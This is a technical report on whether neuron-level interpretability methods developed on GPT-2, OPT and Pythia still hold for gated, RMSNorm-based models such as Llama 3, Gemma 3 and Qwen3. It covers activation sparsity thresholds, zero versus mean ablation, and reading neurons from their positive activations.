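# Interpretability assumptions inherited from older language-model designs, and whether they still hold

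## How language models were built when the methods were made, and how they are built now

Interpretability is the study of which numbers inside a trained neural network carry which information, and which of them cause a given output. Researchers developed most of the standard methods for language models between about 2020 and 2023, on a few networks they could download and inspect. They usually studied GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Meta released OPT, an open replica of GPT-3, in 2022, and the research group EleutherAI followed in 2023 with Pythia, a family of sixteen models trained for scientific study. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) gave the Pythia models separate input and output matrices because earlier work suggested that this makes interpretability easier. Some influential derivations were for simpler toy networks that had only attention layers.

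Almost every component of language models has changed since these methods were made. Developers replaced parts to make training faster or more stable, or to save memory. The old methods still run on the newer models, but their results can be interpreted as before only if the models share certain properties of the older designs, some of which the newer designs lack.

### The parts of a transformer

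All of these models are transformers, the network type that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. The smallest model in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 32 blocks and uses vectors with 4,096 entries.

At every token position the model keeps one running vector. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Elhage and colleagues named the running vector the residual stream in 2021, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, build their whole account around it. In the simplest design the last state of the stream is a plain sum:

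    x_final = x_0 + (all attention-layer outputs) + (all MLP-layer outputs)

Here x_0 is the token vector. A good deal of interpretability consists of splitting a prediction into these terms and asking which one mattered.

A block contains an attention layer and an MLP layer. The attention layer moves information between positions, and it consists of several heads that work side by side. For position i, a head computes a query, W_Q x_i. For every position j up to i it computes a key, W_K x_j, and a value, W_V x_j. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, gives a score. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights a_ij that sum to 1, and the head adds this vector to the stream:

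    head output at i = Σ_j a_ij W_O W_V x_j

So W_Q and W_K fix how much each earlier position counts, while W_V and W_O fix what travels from there.

The multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each position separately. Its hidden units are called neurons, and the smallest Llama 3 model has 14,336 of them per layer, or about 459,000 in total. After the last block, the model normalizes the stream and multiplies it by an output matrix, which yields one number, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

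### Plain and gated MLP layers

GPT-2, OPT and Pythia share the MLP layer of the original transformer, apart from the choice of the function f:

    MLP(x) = W_out f(W_in x)

Row i of W_in is the input vector of neuron i, and column i of W_out is its output vector. The neuron's pre-activation is the dot product of its input vector with x, and applying f to the pre-activation gives the activation. The neuron then adds its output vector, multiplied by the activation, to the stream.

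The function f is also why individual neurons are a natural thing to study. Ferrando and colleagues explain that without f, one could rotate the hidden layer by any orthogonal matrix, undo the rotation in W_out, and get the same output, so no single hidden unit would be special. Because f acts on each unit separately, such a rotation would generally change the output.

Three choices of f matter here:

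    ReLU(x) = max(0, x)
    GELU(x) = x Φ(x)
    SiLU(x) = x σ(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and σ is the logistic function. SiLU also goes by the name Swish.

| Pre-activation | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 2.858 |

ReLU sends every negative number to exactly zero. GELU and SiLU turn negative inputs into small negative outputs, which reach about −0.17 and −0.28 respectively at their lowest and return towards zero as the input becomes more negative. *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) treats all three as a single family, x σ(βx). With β = 1 the formula is SiLU, near β = 1.7 it closely resembles GELU, and as β grows it approaches ReLU. The researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model from scratch several times, on a hundred billion tokens, with different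 members of the family. The models performed very similarly, but their sparsity, meaning the share of neurons with no appreciable activation, rose as the function came closer to ReLU. The choice of function can therefore change what a person studying neurons finds, even when it has little effect on benchmark scores.

The larger change came from Noam Shazeer at Google. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, took the gated linear unit, which Dauphin and colleagues had proposed in 2016, and put it in place of the first half of the MLP layer. The version with SiLU has the name SwiGLU:

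    MLP(x) = W_out (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_in x)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. GeGLU replaces the SiLU in this layer with GELU, and ReGLU replaces it with ReLU. Each neuron has a gate vector, an input vector and an output vector. In the SiLU version, the neuron's gate value is SiLU applied to the dot product of the gate vector with x. Its linear input is the dot product of the input vector with x. The activation is the gate value times the linear input, and it can be positive or negative. For example, if the gate vector's dot product with x is 3 and the linear input is 2, the activation is 2.858 × 2, or about 5.7.

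Papers use different names for these weight matrices. Shazeer called them W, V and W_2. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) uses gate-proj, up-proj and down-proj, which are common in code, and its "up" matrix is W_in here. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, use almost the same terms as this report. Even with these terms, the name W_in can mislead, because the input vector is inside the nonlinear function in a plain neuron, while in a gated neuron the gate vector takes that place and the input vector enters linearly. Someone who adapts an old routine to a new model by matching the name W_in may therefore use the wrong matrix.

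Shazeer tested the idea on T5, an encoder-decoder model with 12 layers on each side, which learned to fill in missing stretches of text. The gate adds a third matrix to each layer, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 in the gated versions to keep the parameter count the same. After 524,288 training steps, the log-perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.679 with GELU and 1.683 with SiLU, compared with 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.633 with GeGLU. Smooth functions without a gate did no better than ReLU, so the improvement came from gating. Even a layer with no nonlinear function, just the product of two linear maps, reached 1.648. Shazeer also repeated a shorter run four times for each design and found random variation of 0.01 or less, while the gap between ReLU and the two best gated versions was about 0.05. Shazeer credited the results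 to "divine benevolence" and offered no explanation for them.

The result held up when Narang and colleagues tested many proposed changes in one shared codebase for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). Most of the changes did not help, but gating lowered the final loss from 1.865 for the plain layer to 1.806 for SwiGLU. Lyu, Xu and colleagues offer an explanation in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). They show for simple two-layer networks that the gate makes the optimization problem better conditioned, so training error falls faster, while the gap between training and test error stays about the same. They describe gated layers as the default in current models. None of these comparisons used the readability of neurons as a criterion.

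Many large models now also split the MLP layer into "experts", each a small gated MLP, and send each token to only a few of them. The biggest model in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) has 128 experts per layer, of which 8 process each token.

### Normalization and where it goes

Transformers rescale vectors at many points, because sums over dozens of layers would otherwise drift in size and upset training. The two common formulas are

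    LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / std(x) + β
    RMSNorm(x)   = γ ⊙ x / RMS(x)

where mean and std run over the entries of the single vector x, RMS(x) is the square root of the average squared entry, and γ and β are learned vectors. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) Take x = (1, 2, 3), with γ all ones and β zero. LayerNorm gives (−1.22, 0, 1.22) and RMSNorm gives (0.46, 0.93, 1.39). Multiply x by ten and neither answer changes: both formulas discard the vector's length. LayerNorm discards its average as well.

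Interpretability software often folds γ into a weight matrix that comes directly after the normalization, which is possible because γ only multiplies entries. Small differences in convention can make the result wrong. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) notes that Gemma 2 multiplies by 1 + γ, so a stored weight of zero leaves the entry unchanged rather than setting it to zero.

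Placement matters more than the formula. Write F for an attention or MLP layer and N for a normalization:

    pre-norm:       x ← x + F(N(x))
    post-norm:      x ← N(x + F(x))
    sandwich norm:  x ← x + N₂(F(N₁(x)))

The original transformer was post-norm, so each layer rescales everything that earlier layers contributed, and the plain sum for x_final no longer holds. GPT-2 moved to pre-norm, which normalizes only the copy of the stream that enters each layer, not the stream itself. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes pre-norm as the most widely used approach and gives stable training as its advantage. Sandwich norm preserves the sum but divides each term by its own size before adding it.

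The labels are unreliable here too, so it is safer to check the update equation. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses "post-norm and pre-norm" for the arrangement in the third equation. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, normalizes only the layer's output, x ← x + N(F(x)). *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) calls this "post-sublayer-norm", and it differs from the post-norm in the second equation.

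Some newer models also apply normalization within attention. QK-norm, in the form given in *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), applies RMSNorm to each query and key before their dot product. This stops attention scores from growing without limit.

### Eight designs side by side

In the table below, "rotary positions" means that the model encodes word order by rotating each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. Older models instead added a position vector to the token vector. "Key sharing" means that several attention heads use the same keys and values, which saves memory.

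| Model | Activation | Normalization | Positions | Keys and values | Residual design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer (2017) | ReLU | LayerNorm, post-norm | Fixed vectors, added to token vectors | Separate for each head | One stream |
| GPT-2 (2019) | GELU | LayerNorm, pre-norm | Learned vectors, added to token vectors | Separate for each head | One stream |
| OPT (2022) | ReLU | LayerNorm, pre-norm (66B model) | Learned vectors, added to token vectors | Separate for each head | One stream |
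| Pythia (2023) | GELU | LayerNorm, pre-norm | Rotary | Separate for each head | One stream; attention and MLP in parallel |
| Llama 3 (2024) | SwiGLU | RMSNorm, pre-norm | Rotary | 8 sets for 32 to 128 heads | One stream |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | GeGLU | RMSNorm, sandwich norm; QK-norm | Rotary, with different settings for local and global layers | Shared within groups of heads | One stream |
| Qwen3 (2025) | SwiGLU | RMSNorm, pre-norm; QK-norm | Rotary | 4 or 8 sets for 16 to 64 heads | One stream |
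| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | SwiGLU with clamped values | RMSNorm, pre-norm; also on queries and keys | Rotary, on 64 of 512 dimensions | One set for all heads; keys double as values | Four streams |

The older half of the table is less uniform than people tend to remember. GPT-2, on which so much neuron work took place, never had ReLU. Its neurons did not produce exact zeros for negative inputs, and any method that assumed they did was approximate from the start. OPT then went back to ReLU: Meta's *OPT* (2022) specifies it for every model in the family. Pythia departs from the usual order of layers. Its attention and MLP layers both take the same stream as input, and the block adds both results at once:

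    x ← x + Attention(N₁(x)) + MLP(N₂(x))

An MLP layer in Pythia cannot use the output of the attention layer in the same block, whereas an MLP layer in GPT-2 can.

Language-model designs have converged since Llama. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined the code of Hugging Face's transformers library, the standard collection of open models. The library gained 48 language-model architectures in 2025. In 39 of them, two or all three of the core blocks come from a different model, and Llama is the most common source. As Türkoğlu points out, some of this reuse reflects how the library's programmers write code rather than how companies design models. The data cannot separate the two. Still, the convergence makes old assumptions easier to check, because an assumption that fails in Llama's layers will probably fail in many other models.

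The remaining differences involve little code. Türkoğlu found that Qwen3's attention code differs from Llama's by two added lines and two changed ones, apart from an optional switch that is off by default. Those lines implement QK-norm, which adds a division to the calculation of every attention score.

*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model that begins to depart from the design the others share. It keeps four parallel vectors, or streams, per token and mixes them at every layer, a design called hyper-connections. According to Raschka, who writes guides to model architectures, the model copies the token vector into all four streams at the start, and a learned step combines them into one vector before the final normalization. The attention layers also merge the keys of neighbouring tokens, with one entry for every 4 tokens in some layers and every 128 in others, so a large attention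 weight does not necessarily correspond to a particular word. The successor model, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), keeps the four streams in a modified form.

Other developers have reduced their use of attention. According to *ArchSpace* (2026), three of every four layers in the Qwen3.5 design are Gated DeltaNet layers, which carry a fixed-size memory forward through the text. Only every fourth layer has attention heads that compare each token with all earlier ones.

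All the models in the table have public weights. The leading closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are absent because these companies do not publish this level of detail. The Gemma Team's remark that Gemma is "co-designed" with Google's Gemini models is the closest thing to a hint about a closed model's design.

### What researchers do to these networks

Most of the methods at issue consist of a few operations. One is ablation, which replaces an internal value, such as one neuron's activation, with zero or with its average over many texts. If the model's predictions then get much worse, the researcher concludes that the model depended on that value.

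In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a question about the capital of France and the same question about Italy, and copies an internal value from the first run into the second. The shift in the answer from Rome towards Paris measures how much of the difference between the prompts that value carried.

Testing thousands of components this way is slow, but attribution can estimate their effects faster. The gradient of the output with respect to an internal value is the rate at which the output changes when that value changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the change of interest gives an estimate of that change's effect. One backward pass through the network gives estimates for every component. When the change of interest is a patch, the method is called attribution patching.

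A sparse autoencoder starts from the suspicion that single neurons are the wrong units. It is a separate small network, trained to rewrite a vector x from inside the model as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. In its basic form,

    z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),    x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

with a penalty that keeps most entries of z at zero and another that keeps x̂ close to x. Researchers call the entries of z features and hope that each stands for one recognizable thing.

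A transcoder is built like a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to produce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input instead of reconstructing its own input. Researchers can then study its sparse units in place of the layer's original neurons.

### Three ways an assumption can fail

Each of these operations depends on a property of the network, which may be an exact identity, an approximation or an observed regularity. A design change undermines each kind of property differently.

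An exact identity follows from a model's equations, so algebra can show whether it still holds in a newer design, without an experiment. In OPT, which uses ReLU, a neuron with a pre-activation of −1 has an activation of zero, so ablating it to zero changes nothing. With SiLU the activation is −0.269, so this is no longer true. When an identity fails, algebra often supplies a replacement. In a sandwich-norm model, for example, the layer outputs still add up to the final residual stream if each output is taken after its second normalization.

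An approximation always has some error, and a new design can make that error larger or smaller. For example, people often treat a smooth activation function as if it were ReLU. The largest error this causes is 0.17 for GELU and 0.28 for SiLU, about 60 per cent more. In a gated neuron, the linear input multiplies this error, so an error of 0.28 becomes 2.8 when the linear input is 10. Whether that matters depends on how often such values occur and what the next layers do with them, which can only be found by measuring the model in question.

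An observed regularity is a pattern that people found empirically and that no equation guarantees. In one example from outside interpretability, two teams reported that running attention and MLP layers in parallel harms models with fewer than 6 billion parameters. Biderman and colleagues later built all the Pythia models this way and found that they performed on par with OPT at every size. Many well-known statements about the insides of language models, such as which layers hold facts or what a certain type of attention head does, are also observed regularities. They may well be true of newer models, but researchers have to check.

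A single design change can cause several problems for older interpretability methods. Replacing ReLU with SwiGLU removes exact zeros from the activations, increases the error from assuming they are still there, and leaves open whether the patterns researchers found in older neurons also appear in newer ones. Each of these has to be tested separately. For example, a small approximation error in a SwiGLU model is no reason to expect its neurons to specialize as OPT's do.

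## Treating a neuron as switched off when its activation is zero

ReLU outputs exactly zero when a neuron's pre-activation is negative, so the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream on that token. Researchers therefore listed the neurons that were active on a token and ignored the rest. They took zero to be a neuron's value when the pattern it responds to is absent. They also tested what a neuron did by setting it to zero, which seemed a neutral intervention because the neuron was usually at zero anyway.

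In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) counted a neuron as active if its activation was strictly positive. In a trained T5-Base model, which uses ReLU, an average of only 3.0% of neurons were active on a token, or about 90 of the 3,072 in each layer. Before training, the share was about 50%, because random weights produce positive and negative pre-activations equally often. It fell during training even though nothing in the training objective rewarded zeros. Different tokens activated different neurons. In the first encoder layer, about 93.5% of neurons were active less than 10% of the time, but no neuron was permanently off.

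However, a short list of active neurons does not guarantee that those neurons mean anything. When Li and colleagues trained an image model on completely random labels, its activations were still sparse, with fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer active. The averages also hide differences between layers. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, found that the first and last layers of small ReLU transformers behave oppositely in many ways.

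The image model normally uses GELU, but Li and colleagues replaced it with ReLU so that they could count the nonzero activations. The change lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Researchers studying a SwiGLU model that has already been trained can't make this replacement.

### Choosing a threshold when nothing is exactly zero

SiLU outputs exactly zero only when its input is zero, apart from rounding at extremely negative inputs. A gated neuron's activation is zero only when its gate value or its linear input is zero. In practice, almost every neuron in a SwiGLU layer contributes something on every token, though often very little. *Mixture-of-Channels* (2025) reports that about 70% of the inputs to SiLU in LLaMA-2 are negative, which puts their gate values between −0.28 and 0. A neuron with a small gate value can still have a large activation if its linear input is large enough.

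To list the active neurons, a researcher therefore has to choose a cutoff. Consider a layer with six gated neurons:

| Neuron | Gate vector · x | Gate value | Linear input | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.858 | 0.05 | 0.143 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.731 | 1.5 | 1.097 |
| C | −1.0 | −0.269 | 6.0 | −1.614 |
| D | −3.0 | −0.142 | 2.0 | −0.285 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.110 | 0.5 | 0.055 |
| F | −6.0 | −0.015 | 1.0 | −0.015 |

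If "active" means an absolute activation above 0.1, the active neurons are A, B, C and D. With a cutoff of 0.5, they are only B and C. Neither cutoff is the correct one. One could also copy the ReLU rule and count a neuron as active when its gate value is positive. The active neurons are then A, B and E. This leaves out C, which has the largest activation in the layer, and includes E, which does almost nothing.

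Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, used this rule on LLaMA-2. For text in each of seven languages, they measured how often each neuron's gate value was above zero, ignoring the linear input. They selected the 1% of neurons whose activity was most concentrated in one or two languages. A neuron also had to be active on enough tokens in at least one language (more than 51.5% in the 70-billion-parameter model). Setting the neurons selected for a language to zero made the model worse mainly at that language.

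The borrowed rule probably did not distort that main result, because the ablation is a separate check that the selected neurons matter, and the same pattern appeared in OPT, where inactive neurons output exactly zero. Because the rule can overlook neurons like C, it is less reliable for deciding how many language-specific neurons there are and which layers hold them. Tang and colleagues counted about 23,000 in the largest model, mostly in the bottom and top layers. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, warns that the method depends heavily on its thresholds. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) still counts a neuron as active when its activation exceeds zero, although *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) found that negative values in some neurons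 carry information.

A better measure is how much a neuron adds to the residual stream, which is its absolute activation times the length of its output vector. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *ReLU² Wins*, ranked the neurons of LLaMA-2 7B this way. Dropping the smallest 70% of contributions lowered average benchmark performance by only about 1%, although together they made up a vector about a fifth as long as the layer's whole output. Dropping 95% lowered performance by more than 5%. This measure still requires a cutoff, but the cutoff's effect on performance is known.

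### Critical sparsity in current models

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, applied one such test to thirteen models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They used a "top-p" rule. For a vector v and a fraction p, it keeps the smallest set K of entries for which

    Σ_{i in K} |v_i| ≥ p · Σ_i |v_i|

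and sets the others to zero. In the six-neuron example, the absolute activations add up to 3.21. Neurons B and C supply 84% of this, so they are enough for p = 0.8, while p = 0.9 also requires D.

The cutoff adapts to each vector, which makes the rule easy to move between models but also lets one neuron's value affect whether another is on the list. If C's linear input were 60 instead of 6, C alone would supply more than 90% of the total. B would then no longer be on the list for p = 0.9, although its contribution had not changed. Very large values occur in real models, and Szatkowski and colleagues suspect that they explain some unusually high sparsity figures in individual layers of Gemma 3 27B.

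The team tested the MLP layer's input, gate values, linear inputs and activations separately, applying the same p to every layer without retraining. They measured accuracy on nine question-answering and text-completion tasks. They define critical sparsity as the largest share of entries the rule can set to zero while the model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. The table gives critical sparsity in per cent for the pretrained models, averaged over the tasks.

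| Model | Layer input | Gate values | Linear inputs | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.5 | 22.8 | 33.0 | 50.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.6 | 28.5 | 39.7 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.0 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 69.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.8 | 53.0 | 42.0 | 74.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.1 | 26.5 | 28.8 | 44.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.9 | 25.5 | 37.1 | 49.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.3 | 28.0 | 30.5 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 42.0 | 17.2 | 29.2 | 46.5 |
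| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 40.1 | 25.9 | 35.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 39.4 | 39.6 | 43.5 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.9 | 37.3 | 43.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 47.4 | 48.0 | 52.3 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 54.1 | 40.2 | 52.5 | 65.7 |

Every model tolerates the most sparsity in its activations. Larger models generally tolerate more, but Qwen2.5 3B tolerates more than the 32B model. Later training also changes how much activation sparsity a model tolerates. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B reaches 84%, ten points above the pretrained version, while Qwen2.5 3B falls from 71% to 60%.

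In ten of the thirteen models, the gate values tolerate less sparsity than the layer's raw input, which has not been through any activation function. In the other three, the gate values tolerate at most 2.2 points more. This is surprising because the activation function pushes negative inputs towards zero, and one might therefore expect the gate values to show most clearly which neurons are off.

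*SGA-Sparse* (Yin and Li, 2026) kept only 15% of the neurons in each MLP layer of Llama 3.2 3B, choosing them by the size of either the gate value or the linear input. Choosing by linear input gave an average accuracy 9.8 points higher than choosing by gate value. After 10 billion tokens of training with this restriction in place, choosing by gate value was better by 1.5 points. The gate can therefore be trained to work as a switch, but ordinary training does not make it a reliable one.

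In most models, critical sparsity also depends on the task, so the number of neurons that matter depends partly on the test used. Szatkowski and colleagues found that models tend to tolerate more sparsity on tasks they do well, with many exceptions. In LLaDA-8B, a model built like Llama 3 8B that generates text by filling in masked words over several passes, critical sparsity for activations is 51% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and 83% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which splits its MLP layers into 128 experts, critical sparsity averaged over the experts was nearly the same for every task.

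### What tolerance of sparsification shows

These figures describe something weaker than the 3% in T5. In Llama 3.1 8B, a critical sparsity of 51.9% leaves about 6,900 of the 14,336 neurons in every layer, or about 220,000 in the whole model, for a single token. Szatkowski and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound, and selecting a fixed share of neurons in each layer leaves somewhat fewer. In *Prox*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept only the 30% of neurons with the largest absolute activations, and perplexity rose by less than 3% in most of the models they tested. That would still be about 4,300 neurons in a layer as wide as Llama's.

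A network's tolerance for losing neurons also doesn't show that the dropped neurons were "off" in any special sense. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) found that in Llama 3 8B, the entries of the vectors entering each layer roughly follow a Gaussian distribution. The activations inside the MLP layer are closer to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero and longer tails. In a long vector, the half of the entries closest to zero accounts for only 7% of the squared length if the entries are Gaussian, and 3% if they follow a Laplace distribution. A network could lose that half with little effect even if every entry varied smoothly and none had an off state.

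The results for the layer input support this reading. Its entries are coordinates of the normalized residual stream, not neurons, yet Qwen2.5 32B can do without 54% of them. This much sparsity is therefore poor evidence that neurons act as switches, let alone that each one represents a recognizable concept.

Given the results, a researcher who looks only at the larger activations on a token will probably still see most of what produces a correct benchmark answer. A 99% accuracy criterion cannot show whether the small activations affect other behaviour, such as the wording of an answer or the model's confidence.

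### Replacing a neuron with zero or with its average

Without a natural "off" value, it is also unclear what to replace a neuron with. Suppose that over many texts a neuron's activation has mean μ and variance σ². The average squared change in its activation is then

    zero ablation:   σ² + μ²
    mean ablation:   σ²

If a neuron's mean activation μ is zero, zero ablation and mean ablation are the same. If μ is 2 and the standard deviation σ is 0.5, the mean squared change in activation is 4.25 under zero ablation and 0.25 under mean ablation. About 94% of the zero-ablation figure comes from removing a constant that later layers received on every token during training. The model may then perform badly because its residual stream has moved to values unlike those in training, and a researcher could mistake this for evidence that the neuron carried important information about the text. *How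 Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) likewise objects that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value.

How much this matters depends on whether real neurons have means far from zero. A GPT-2 neuron whose pre-activation stays near −1 has a usual activation of about −0.16. In gated neurons the linear input can have either sign, so positive and negative activations may largely cancel in the mean. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* plots activations for Llama 3 8B that average zero, but the plots combine all the neurons in a layer, so a few neurons with unusual means would not show up.

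Measurements on other parts of the network suggest that such exceptions exist. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) studied the values of units inside attention heads, just before the output matrix. Most units had values centred on zero, but a minority did not, and some had two peaks. The team randomly chose half of these units in Mistral 7B and replaced each unit's value with a constant. Next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 48.0% when the constant was zero, 49.7% when it was the unit's mean and 51.3% when it was the unit's most common value. The differences were small, and no constant was best in every model tested.

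Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, zeroed the 1% of residual-stream entries that responded most strongly to a given type of grammatical error. Across seven models, this lowered accuracy at telling correct sentences from incorrect ones by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 points for randomly chosen entries. When they used the mean instead of zero, the loss was again larger than for random entries, so the choice of zero does not explain the whole effect.

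In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) directly compared three replacement values for gated MLP neurons. They used a gradient-based estimate to select the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for each of 46 tasks in four domains. In Qwen2.5 32B, they replaced each selected neuron's activation with zero, its mean, or its value on a similar prompt that has a different answer. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on other tasks from the same domain.

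| Domain | Zero | Mean | Value from the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8.5 | 6.2 | 19.6 |
| Formal reasoning | 6.2 | 8.0 | 32.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 3.7 | 1.8 | 14.9 |
| Social reasoning | 1.5 | 1.9 | 5.6 |

With every replacement method, accuracy fell more on tasks from the same domain than on tasks from other domains, so the main finding, that related tasks share neurons, does not depend on the method. However, the method does affect the size of the drop. Zero ablation lowers accuracy twice as much as mean ablation for physical reasoning, but less than mean ablation for formal reasoning. The drops in the last column are largest because those replacement values push the model towards a wrong answer. Percentages from studies that used different replacements are therefore not comparable.

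The cutoff for selecting neurons has a similar effect on the results. Across six models, Han and colleagues found that when they selected the top 0.05% of neurons, tasks in the same domain shared 5.4 times as many selected neurons as tasks in different domains. When they selected the top 5%, the ratio was only 1.4. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) found that the ablation method can also affect which components are identified, since zero and mean ablation produced circuits of similar size but with partly different components.

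Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Resting Neurons, Active Insights*, tested whether zero is neutral in another way. They set the smallest half of the values entering the weight matrices of Llama 3 8B to zero, which raised perplexity from 6.75 to 8.34. Adding a learned vector to each layer, the same one for every input, lowered it to 7.83. This reversed about a third of the increase, even though a constant cannot replace information about a particular text. The constant did not help when only the smallest quarter of the values were set to zero, so zero is nearly neutral for the smallest values and less neutral when larger ones are also set to zero.

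### Models in which the zeros are exact again

Some developers have brought exact zeros back, mainly to save computation. One approach is to modify a trained model and continue training it. *ReLU Strikes Back* did this by replacing SiLU with ReLU. A neuron with a ReLU gate has an activation of exactly zero whenever its gate vector's dot product with x is negative. Yin and Li describe two later methods, ProSparse and TwELL, that add a penalty during the continued training to produce more zeros. Their own method keeps SiLU but lets only the neurons with the largest gate values contribute. After about 30 billion tokens of training with this method, 75 to 85% of neurons are at zero on each token, and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters are within 2.7 points of their original accuracy.

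These retrofits give a researcher a definite list of active neurons, but in an altered model. Billions of tokens of further training may change what the neurons do, as the reversal in Yin and Li's comparison of gate values and linear inputs shows. Researchers need to check findings about the retrofitted model separately before applying them to the original.

Other models have exact zeros from the start because they use squared ReLU, f(x) = max(0, x)², usually without a gate. Zhang and colleagues trained models of the same size with different activation functions and found that squared ReLU performed about as well as SwiGLU. It lost less than 0.1% of performance when nearly 90% of neurons were inactive. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured Nemotron-H-8B, an NVIDIA model that combines MLP layers with attention and recurrent Mamba layers. On average, 92.7% of its MLP activations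 were exactly zero, and the share was at least 91.7% in each of 256 batches of text. In a much smaller squared-ReLU model, the share rose from about 50% to 82% during training, much as it had in T5.

In Nemotron-H, neurons can again be counted as active when their activation is nonzero, and about 7% are active on an average token. Some of these still hardly matter. Zhang and colleagues found that many positive activations are negligible even in ReLU models, and Nemotron-H's squaring widens the gap between small and large activations. For example, a pre-activation of 0.1 becomes 0.01, while 3 becomes 9.

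The advice about ablation also changes for these models. If a neuron is at zero on 93% of tokens and at 10 on the other 7%, its mean is 0.7, so mean ablation would pass later layers a value the neuron never produces. Zero is the better replacement here because it is the neuron's usual value.

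## Reading a neuron only from its positive activations

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually collect the texts on which its activation is highest and look for something they have in common. This is a sensible way to start in a ReLU network, where the activation is never negative, so the neuron can add its output vector to the residual stream but never subtract it. Neurons in most current models can do both, and a gated neuron can subtract its output vector as strongly as it adds it, so a label based on the highest activations may describe only half of what the neuron does.

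### From image concepts to automated labels

The practice came from computer vision. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) traces it to Network Dissection, a method by Bau and colleagues that uses images annotated with concepts. The user sets a threshold for each neuron so that only the top 0.5% of its activations exceed it. The neuron's label is the concept whose annotated areas overlap most with the areas where its activation exceeds the threshold. Mu and Andreas later kept the threshold but extended the labels to logical formulas, such as one concept but not another.

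La Rosa and colleagues tested what the threshold leaves out. They clustered each neuron's nonzero activations by value and searched for the best label for each cluster. The labels changed with the activation range, and lower thresholds favoured different categories of concept. A label based only on the top activations can therefore be incomplete even when the sign of the activations doesn't matter.

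Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the practice in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) by having GPT-4 label every neuron in GPT-2. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) describes the procedure. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and, for each neuron, took the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token. GPT-4 received these excerpts with the activation on each token and wrote a short description. A language model then used the description to predict the neuron's activations on a scale from 0 to 10, and the description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real values. The average score was only 0.151.

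The scale has no negative numbers, so it can't represent negative activations. In GPT-2 these are small, because GELU never goes below −0.17, while positive activations have no upper limit.

### Two sources of negative activations

Neurons can have negative activations partly because GELU and SiLU dip slightly below zero for negative pre-activations. The dip is deepest at a pre-activation of about −0.75 for GELU and −1.28 for SiLU. A GELU neuron's activation is −0.154 at a pre-activation of −0.5 and −0.004 at −3. ReLU would return zero for both, so later layers could not distinguish them.

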